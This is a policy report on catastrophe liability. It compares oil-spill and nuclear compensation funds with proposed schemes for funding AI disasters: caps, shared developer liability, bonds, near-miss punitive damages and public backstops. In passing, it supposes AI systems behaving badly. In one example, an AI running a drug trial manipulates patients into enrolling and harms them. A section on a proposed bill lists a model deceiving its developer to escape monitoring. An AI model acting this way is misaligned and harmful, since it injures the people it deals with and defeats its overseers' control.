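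Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance up to the owner's limit, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The limit is 4.51 million SDR for ships of up to 5,000 tons, plus 631 SDR for each additional ton, to a maximum of 89.77 million. These are tons of ship size, not of oil. For a ship of 42,820 tons, the limit is:

4,510,000 + (42,820 − 5,000) × 631 = about 28.4 million SDR, or $40 million

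If that is not enough, two international funds add money, up to a fixed total:

| Source | Who pays | Most that victims can receive in total |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner's insurance | The owner | 89.77 million SDR (about $126 million) |
| 1992 Fund | Companies that receive oil in 123 member countries | 203 million SDR (about $284 million) |
| Supplementary Fund | Companies that receive oil in 34 of those countries | 750 million SDR (about $1.05 billion) |

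Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year pay the 1992 Fund a fixed sum per tonne. The fund collects money for a large spill after it happens. Member countries reported 1.43 billion tonnes of this oil for 2024, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Even if the fund had to pay nearly all of its 203 million SDR for one spill, the cost would be about 20 cents a tonne, or less than 3 cents a barrel.

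The oil compensation funds spread the cost of spills across borders by charging companies that receive oil. Companies in India received 17 per cent of the oil in 2024 and those in Japan 10 per cent, so they pay much of the cost of spills elsewhere. Since 1978 the funds have paid £823 million for damage from more than 150 incidents, though the Supplementary Fund has never paid anything.

Ship size is a poor guide to the damage a spill can do. In February 2023 the *Princess Empress*, a tanker of only 508 tons, sank off the Philippine island of Mindoro. More than 40,000 people and organisations claimed compensation, most of them in fishing. By the end of 2025 the 1992 Fund had paid 2.4 billion pesos (roughly $40 million), while the owner's liability was capped at about $6 million.

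### What happens when there isn't enough money

If valid claims exceed the limit, everyone receives the same proportion:

share paid = limit ÷ total valid claims

If valid claims totalled 1 billion SDR and the limit were 750 million, each claimant would receive 75 per cent of their claim. A hotel that lost 100,000 SDR would get 75,000, and a government that spent 200 million on cleaning beaches would get 150 million. In a country that belonged to the 1992 Fund but not the Supplementary Fund, the limit would be 203 million and each claimant would receive 20.3 per cent.

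The funds can't calculate this share until they know the total. If they paid the earliest claims in full, they might have little left for later ones, so they start with a low percentage and raise it as the total becomes clearer.

The *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999. The fund was cautious at first because it did not know how much tourism businesses had lost. It raised payments from 60 to 80 per cent of losses after tax records made the claims clearer, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *More Erika payments*. It later raised them to 100 per cent (Liability Risk and Insurance's *Fund agrees to pay 100% of Erika claims*). The French government and the oil company Total had agreed to let other victims be paid first, which left more money for hotels and fishing businesses.

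### The *Prestige*

In November 2002 the tanker *Prestige* broke apart off north-western Spain and spilled about 63,200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The compensation limits then in force made only €171.5 million available. By September 2005 Spain, France and Portugal had submitted claims of about €930 million, according to IOPC Funds' *Incidents Involving the 1992 Fund* (2005).

The 1992 Fund initially paid only 15 per cent of losses. *Prestige payments limited*, in Liability Risk and Insurance, reported that France's environment minister condemned the decision on television as premature. The initial figure proved accurate. After a judgment by Spain's Supreme Court, the fund calculated a final payment of 15.22 per cent for victims in the Spanish case (IOPC Funds (2022)). The shipowner's insurance provided only 2.57 percentage points of that.

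Governments protected many victims from the shortfall. Spain received advance payments on condition that it compensated everyone with a valid claim there, according to IOPC Funds (2016). France put its own claim last, so individual French victims received 30 per cent.

Spain has also tried to recover more from the owner's insurer. Its Supreme Court found that the owner had lost the right to limit its liability and that the insurer owed up to $1 billion, the policy's limit. The EU's highest court later ruled that legal proceedings in Britain could not block recognition of the Spanish judgment (Insurance Insider's *EU court sides with Spanish authorities over Prestige oil spill*). The fund still listed the case as open at the end of 2025, 23 years after the spill.

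Governments created the Supplementary Fund in May 2003, six months after the *Prestige* sank. Its new limit of 750 million SDR was worth about €953 million at the exchange rate used for that spill. This was slightly more than all the claims submitted by 2005, so the new limit could have allowed full compensation instead of a payment of 15 per cent.

### Spills without an owner

In February 2024 the barge *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago and spilled about 4,650 tonnes of fuel oil, some of which reached Bonaire. The barge had no insurer, and investigators still have not established who owned it. Its tug, the *Solo Creed*, was later arrested in Angola but escaped.

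The 1992 Fund still paid victims about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly $6.5 million) by the end of 2025. No company in Trinidad and Tobago received enough oil by sea in 2024 to owe a contribution, so the money comes from companies in other countries. A scheme can therefore compensate people even if the company that harmed them has disappeared, as long as other contributors remain.

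Uninsured tankers are a growing danger because many old ships now carry oil in breach of sanctions, often under false documents. Insurance Day's *Oil industry scheme may have to pay for uninsured shadow fleet spill* reports an official as saying that the fund would probably have to cover a spill from one of these ships unless it resulted from hostilities. Honest companies would then pay for damage caused by shipowners who had saved money by avoiding insurance. Banking restrictions could delay the fund's payments.

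### Do caps subsidise danger?

Critics of liability limits say they let companies keep the profits of a dangerous activity while victims or taxpayers bear part of the cost. The size of this subsidy depends on how likely a severe accident is. If an American reactor accident cost $100 billion, the Price-Anderson scheme would leave about $84 billion unpaid. If each reactor had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of such an accident, the subsidy would be $84,000 per reactor each year. At one in 10,000, it would be $8.4 million.

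Published estimates also differ widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor each year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and reduced the estimate to about $2 million. The World Nuclear Association cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the subsidy is probably less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new reactor. The subsidy may therefore be small for each unit of electricity, but people whose losses fall above the limit may still go uncompensated.

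Supporters of a cap reply that even under unlimited liability, a company can't pay more than it has. Trout argues that a company's ability to pay already limits its liability in practice, so victims are better off if the law sets a cap well above that amount and requires the company to insure up to it.

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion in damage and the operator has assets of $4 billion. With unlimited liability and no insurance, victims would get at most $4 billion. With a $6 billion cap and compulsory insurance up to the cap, they would get $6 billion. With the same compulsory insurance and no cap, they could get $6 billion from insurers and the other $4 billion from the operator. In this example, victims benefit from the insurance requirement, not from the cap.

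A government can require insurance without limiting liability. Germany made its reactor operators liable without limit but required each plant to have €2.5 billion of financial security, partly through insurance. The policy's limit capped the insurer's losses, so the insurer did not need a cap on the operator's liability too.

Existing caps often fail Trout's test of being higher than the company could pay. Several American reactor owners have assets worth tens of billions of dollars. Yet if one of them caused a $30 billion accident, then beyond its own insurance it would owe no more per reactor than owners whose reactors were running safely. Japan had no limit on liability, and after a 1999 accident at a fuel plant in Tokai-mura, the plant's parent company paid 13.5 billion yen, while insurance paid only 1 billion.

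The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster also shows how much a liability cap could have cost victims. American law capped liability for economic and environmental damage from an offshore oil well at $75 million in most cases. BP waived the cap and eventually paid more than $65 billion in clean-up costs, compensation and penalties. The largest AI developers are also rich enough that a low cap could protect their shareholders more than their victims.

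The case for caps is stronger when companies would otherwise refuse to do something the public wants. The Congressional Research Service considers the Price-Anderson limits crucial to the start of commercial nuclear power, and the industry still regards them as a condition for building reactors in the United States. Japan built dozens of reactors without a cap, although its law provided for government help if an operator could not pay. Investors may have needed protection, but it did not have to be a limit on what victims could claim.

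Shared funds can also weaken the incentive to be careful. A refinery that uses old, badly maintained tankers pays the same oil levy per tonne as one that uses new ships. American reactor owners would likewise pay equal shares after an accident, however safe their own plants, although this does give them a reason to monitor one another's safety.

### What made these schemes possible

The nuclear and oil schemes can both identify their contributors. The NRC knows how many reactors belong to the pool, and governments can ask ports how much oil each company received. Even so, 30 members of the 1992 Fund had failed to submit all their oil reports by the end of 2025, and the Dominican Republic had not reported since 1999. The fund can now send bills based on its own estimates. Frontier AI developers would be easier to count in one respect, because there are few of them.

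Investigators can usually trace nuclear and oil damage to its source. Radioactive fallout contains substances that identify a reactor accident, and chemists can compare oil on a beach with oil from a ship's tank. A victim can claim from the 1992 Fund without identifying the ship that caused a spill, but must prove that the oil came from a ship. A pathogen would carry no comparable evidence that its maker had used a chatbot, let alone which one.

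The schemes also define what counts as damage. The oil treaties cover lost income, clean-up and reasonable work to restore the environment, but not the harm to nature itself. Spain's Supreme Court awarded €554 million for environmental and moral damage from the *Prestige* spill, and the fund owed none of it. A narrow definition leaves some harm uncompensated, but it lets contributors estimate what they might owe. An AI scheme could apply a similar definition more easily to a hospital's losses from a cyberattack than to the effects of disinformation on an election.

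The possible losses were also small enough for contributors to share. The American nuclear pool and the site's insurance could provide $16.3 billion, less than 0.1 per cent of the $20 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States.

Governments often created or strengthened these schemes in response to disasters. The wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* off Cornwall in 1967 led to the first oil treaties. Governments raised the limits by about 50 per cent after the *Erika* spill and added the Supplementary Fund after the *Prestige* spill. Chernobyl led them to link the Paris and Vienna conventions and later to negotiate the Convention on Supplementary Compensation.

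The Price-Anderson Act is the main exception, because Congress passed it before any serious accident at an American power reactor. Congress acted because manufacturers and electricity companies were unwilling to risk ruin. Private insurers offered only $60 million of cover, so the government added $500 million and limited the industry's liability to the combined $560 million. Companies would not build without this limit, so Congress could require them to carry insurance in return. AI developers are already building models without a liability limit, so a government that offered them one would have less bargaining power.

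## Proposals to pay for AI catastrophes

Lawyers and insurers have proposed several ways to pay for an AI disaster that costs more than the responsible developer owns. The money could come from insurers, rival developers, investors or taxpayers. Three imaginary disasters help to compare the proposals:

- A faulty update from a small developer disrupts thousands of businesses and costs them $5 billion. The developer has $1 billion.
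- A criminal uses a large developer's model to attack power grids and payment systems, causing $200 billion of damage. The developer can pay $80 billion.
- Someone uses the same large developer's model to make a pathogen. The pandemic costs $20 trillion, roughly what Covid-19 cost the United States in 2026 dollars according to Trout and colleagues.

The software failure has a close precedent in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost large American companies $5.4 billion.

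### Liability with and without a limit

Trout proposes making frontier developers strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", which are events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Lawmakers would decide which events count, using criteria such as the size of the loss, the type of weapon or the damage to critical infrastructure. Victims could claim compensation only from the developer.

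He would cap this liability well above what the developer could pay and require insurance. He expects that a cap much higher than $200 billion would mainly make developers build less, and doubts it would make them more careful. He also thinks the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and an insurance premium would make them pay for the risk even if they didn't believe in it.

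However, Trout later estimated that one company could buy only about $20 billion of private insurance. If the law required cover up to a $200 billion cap, most of the cover would have to come from other sources.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a template for American state laws, imposes strict liability with no cap. It applies if a developer's models cause 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Deaths, injuries and property damage count cumulatively toward these thresholds over 12 months. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model is liable for the whole loss, but can recover part of it from the others. A company that lets people download a model remains liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

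The template doesn't require insurance, so businesses hurt by the $5 billion software failure could win in court and still collect only $1 billion. They might not win, because most of their loss would be missed sales rather than damaged property. To win, they would probably have to show that the failure disrupted critical infrastructure.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that a cap like the one for nuclear plants makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. If it is meant to prevent catastrophes, a cap removes part of the incentive. But the large developer in the example can't pay more than $80 billion, so removing the cap would not make it more careful about losses above that amount.

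### Making developers pay for one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurers. If an insurer fails, the others help pay its customers' claims.

After the infrastructure attack, the responsible developer would pay $80 billion and its rivals together would owe $120 billion. Four equally risky rivals would owe $30 billion each. Developers would therefore have a reason to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree to outside audits.

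A developer might take more risks if it knew that rivals would pay. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the developer spend everything it has before rivals pay anything. But he worries that bankruptcy could interrupt the developer's safety work or let a less careful company buy its technology, so he also considers asking rivals to pay sooner and treating their money as a loan.

Each rival's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman would estimate from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly show how big a developer is, not how careful. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) makes a similar complaint about the fees the US government charged nuclear plants for indemnity. The fees depended on a plant's maximum power, so running the plant more safely did not reduce them.

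The rivals would also have to raise the money soon after a disaster that might have damaged their own businesses. A mutual owned by the developers could collect premiums in advance, but if five members each paid $2 billion a year and nobody made a claim, it would need five years to save $50 billion and 20 years to save $200 billion. Trout and colleagues do not expect ordinary insurers to supply most of the mutual's money. It would therefore need the right to demand more from its members after a disaster, as the American nuclear pool can.

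Friedman thinks developers might voluntarily form a mutual insurer if the law made them liable for one another. Many large American law firms insure themselves through mutuals, although they compete for clients.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can also raise money from investors by selling catastrophe bonds. The investors receive high interest while a trust holds their money. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money, and the insurer uses it to pay claims.

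Catastrophe bonds make money available immediately, but they are an expensive form of cover. If investors put up $2 billion and have a 1 per cent chance each year of losing it all, their expected loss is $20 million a year. But if they want 8 per cent a year for taking the risk, the cover costs $160 million a year. Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber insurance market.

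Some supporters hope that bond prices would show how likely investors think an AI catastrophe is. Trout and colleagues are sceptical because developers know much more about the risk than investors do. Someone would still have to assess the danger carefully before selling the bond.

An AI catastrophe bond would also need a clear test for when investors lose their money. A hurricane bond can use wind speed, but an AI bond might require proof that a model caused the disaster. A bond that covered every severe pandemic would not need this proof, but its price would be a poor measure of AI risk. The World Bank arranged this kind of pandemic cover in 2017. The cover provided about $196 million for Covid-19, but the conditions for payment were not met until April 2020, when the disease had already spread worldwide.

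### Charging developers for near misses

A developer that would be bankrupt after a $200 billion disaster has no financial reason to prevent a $20 trillion one. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts make developers pay for this risk earlier, through punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

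In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates patients into taking part. Some become ill and sue. The court makes the company pay for their injuries and adds a charge for the risk that a similar failure could have caused a catastrophe.

Let q be the chance that a model causes an uninsurable loss H, and p the chance that it causes a warning event that the developer can pay for. The extra charge after a warning is:

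qH / p

Before anything happens, the developer has a chance p of paying this charge, so its expected payment is p × qH/p = qH, the expected cost of the catastrophe. If q is 1 in 10,000 and H is $10 trillion, that cost is $1 billion. A precaution that halved q would cut the developer's expected payment by $500 million.

| Chance of a warning event (p) | Extra charge after a warning |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | $2 billion |
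| 10 per cent | $10 billion |
| 1 per cent | $100 billion |
| 0.1 per cent | $1 trillion |

The large developer in the example could pay $10 billion but not $100 billion. Weil therefore says that the method works only if warnings are much more common than catastrophes. The largest loss the charges can account for is the most a developer and its insurers could pay, multiplied by the number of warnings per catastrophe. With $20 billion available, that is $20 trillion if there are 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, but $200 billion if there are ten.

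Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a more general formula for the extra amount S that each plaintiff would receive:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected uninsurable loss, qH. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by 10 per cent. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

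If there is only one possible warning event and it would cost C, then C_T is pC and the two E terms are equal. The formula becomes qH × C/(pC), which is qH/p.

This would work only if courts used expected harm. Weil also suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system actually caused. In the example with a 10 per cent chance of a warning, that estimate would reduce the extra charge from $10 billion to $1 billion. The developer's expected payment would be only $100 million, a tenth of the expected catastrophic loss.

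A jury would also need an estimate of q. Weil suggests that testers list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then estimate how likely the model is to be capable of each one and how likely it would be to do it. The total would be a minimum estimate because the list might be incomplete.

Trout expects these estimates to vary widely between courts and thinks developers might prefer to spend money on lawyers instead of safety. He also warns that such large punitive damages could violate the constitutional right to due process. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said punitive damages ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. If the patients in the drug trial received $10 million, a $10 billion charge would be 1,000 times that amount.

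Developers might also prevent the warnings without preventing the catastrophe. If better filters reduced p from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but q stayed the same and the court still used the old value of p, the developer's expected payment would fall from $1 billion to $100 million. Weil acknowledges this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and says courts should give great weight to how closely each injury is linked to the catastrophe.

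Liability can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, as Ramakrishnan warns in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. A developer that looked for near misses might find evidence that would help someone sue it.

### Government fees and backstops

Under Trout's proposed AI Disaster Insurance Program, developers would instead pay a fee before each large training run, and the government would take on their liability for uninsurable losses. With the same q and H, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $1 billion, whether or not a warning event happened.

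The government would set the fee by surveying experts, most of them independent of the developers. Each expert would estimate the risk and predict how the others would answer. Under a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, experts would then earn more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion, so an expert usually does best by answering honestly.

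Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The method rewards experts for honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong. If they underestimated the risk by a factor of ten, the fee would be a tenth of what it should be.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research by matching developers' contributions. Under the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If only one developer contributed, giving $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula directs more money to research that several developers consider useful, although they could abuse it by secretly agreeing to fund one another's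 projects.

A government could also act as a backstop, paying only after private insurers and the industry have paid their shares. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but wait for better data on AI incidents before deciding how much it should cover. Trout and colleagues suggest the government could demand better security from developers in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous capabilities.

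*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that a public scheme could let companies keep their profits while taxpayers bear the losses. Trout and colleagues reply that a government can't credibly promise to do nothing after a disaster, so taxpayers already bear some of this risk. That is a good reason to charge developers in advance. The US government's backstop for terrorism insurance doesn't charge insurers in advance, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

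### How much would victims receive?

The table shows how much each proposal could add to what the responsible developer can pay, assuming that a court has found the developer liable, four rivals can pay $100 billion each, and a mutual has already saved $50 billion.

| Source of money | Software failure ($4 billion short) | Infrastructure attack ($120 billion short) | Pandemic ($19.92 trillion short) |
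|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Compulsory insurance of $20 billion | $4 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Shared liability among rivals | $4 billion | $120 billion | $400 billion |
| Mutual's savings | $4 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Catastrophe bonds worth $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Government backstop | $4 billion | $120 billion | Perhaps several trillion dollars |
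| Near-miss damages | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Compulsory insurance would cover the software failure. After the infrastructure attack, only the rivals or the government could pay the whole shortfall. In the hypothetical pandemic, the responsible developer and its rivals could together pay just 2.4 per cent of the loss. Congress approved about $4.6 trillion for Covid-19 relief, less than a third of the $16 trillion that Friedman gives as the estimated cost of Covid-19 to the United States.

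Near-miss damages would not help pay for the attack or the pandemic, because that money would have gone to victims of earlier accidents. But they might have given the developer a reason to prevent the catastrophe, which the other sources of money would not necessarily do.

### Criminals and causation

The criminal who attacked the power grid would be liable but could not pay $200 billion. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) consider terrorists similarly hard to deter with lawsuits. This raises the question of whether the developer should pay. Weil thinks a developer that ran the usual safety tests would probably not be liable under ordinary negligence law if someone bypassed its safeguards.

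Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but not the need to show that the model caused the harm. A criminal who used the model might have succeeded with another model or with no AI at all. If the model raised the chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent, two-thirds of the successful attacks would have failed without it. If it raised the chance only from 20 to 30 per cent, one-third would have failed without it.

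If a court asked whether the model "more likely than not" caused the harm, it could order full payment in the first example and none in the second. Lawmakers could instead make the developer pay in proportion to the probability that the model caused the harm. For the $200 billion attack, that would be about $133 billion in the first example and $67 billion in the second. This would give developers a reason to reduce even modest help to criminals.

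After a pandemic, investigators might know that AI had helped cause it but not which model was used. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980, when women harmed by a drug couldn't identify which company had made it. The court let them claim damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market share. The same approach might work for several similar AI models, but only if there was evidence that someone had used one of them.

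Friedman accepts that shared liability depends on solving these problems. If courts rarely find the first developer liable, its rivals will rarely have to pay.

### Foreign victims and developers outside the scheme

Most victims of a pandemic would live outside the developer's home country. An American backstop could limit its payments to Americans, so foreign victims would need either a right to claim or an international fund.

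*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* suggests that an international arrangement could combine strict liability, shared funds, a single responsible party and risk-sharing between countries. The paper describes how Covid-19 vaccine programmes compensated people for injuries without making them prove fault, including in countries with weak courts. An AI fund could similarly pay foreign hospitals after a cyberattack without each having to sue in the United States.

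Choosing who should contribute would be harder. A start-up in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on an American model, and the chatbot might give harmful advice to patients in several countries. The start-up might have too little money to compensate them, while the American developer might have had no control over how the start-up used the model. Countries with small AI industries might also refuse to pay for risks created in the United States or China.

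The Future of Life Institute's template would make the frontier developer liable. As worded, it would let foreign victims sue if the model was available in the state that passed the law. But Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, points out that a court's judgment may be useless if the developer has few assets in the court's country. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments. Such treaties would not cover a developer in a country that refused to join, and governments that use AI themselves are often immune from lawsuits.

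A strict national scheme could also lead developers to move abroad. An international fund could pay victims of a developer that had not joined, as the oil fund can when a ship has no known owner. Its members would then pay for a competitor's mistakes, which might give them a reason to lobby for wider membership.

### Why no fund can compensate for extinction

Since nobody would be left to receive a payment after extinction, a fund could only affect the risk beforehand, by charging developers for it.

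In principle, lawmakers could still charge developers a fee equal to the expected harm from extinction. If they valued each life at $10 million, 8 billion lives would be worth $80 quadrillion. The developer of a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would owe $80 billion, which is everything the large developer in the example has. At one in 100,000, the fee would be $800 billion, more than that developer and its four rivals could pay together.

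A fee that no developer can pay is effectively a ban. Lawmakers would therefore be deciding how much extinction risk to allow, even if they called it setting a price. They could make that decision openly and give a regulator the power to stop a developer that exceeded the limit. Weil generally prefers liability to detailed safety rules, but says that approval before release, as with medicines, may be necessary if warning events prove rare.

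No test could reliably show that a model's chance of causing extinction was below one in a million, so rules would have to focus on things inspectors can check, such as security, containment and whether the model has specified dangerous abilities. These rules might be too strict or miss something important, but they could prevent harm without anyone putting a price on it.

### Bills and company positions in late 2026

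In September 2026, US senators from both parties were negotiating a bill focused on preventing AI harm. It could let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent such harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

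Anthropic wants the government to block models only if they threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The proposal is in a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October. In 2024 the company told California lawmakers that it favored holding developers responsible for catastrophes that happen over enforcing rules beforehand. Weil objected that this approach could not deter a developer from risking extinction.

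In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from some lawsuits over catastrophic harm if they had not caused it intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Developers would also have to publish safety and transparency reports (Tech Newsday, 2026, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*). If such a law covered the $200 billion attack, a developer that had been careless but not reckless might owe nothing. Friedman's scheme would then have no unpaid liability to pass on to the developer's rivals.

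Other federal proposals would expand liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems and require foreign providers to register an agent. On 30 September, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, a House Democrat published a draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

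The FRONTIER Act, the bill that would require outside audits, could also help lawmakers define a near miss. Its critical safety incidents include theft of a model's files, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026).

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Schwarcz and Wolff note that California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that put more emphasis on liability.

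The European Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in July 2025, according to CSIS. The EU's updated product liability rules include software and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. They let individuals claim for injuries and some property damage, but they would not cover the income businesses lost in the $5 billion software failure.
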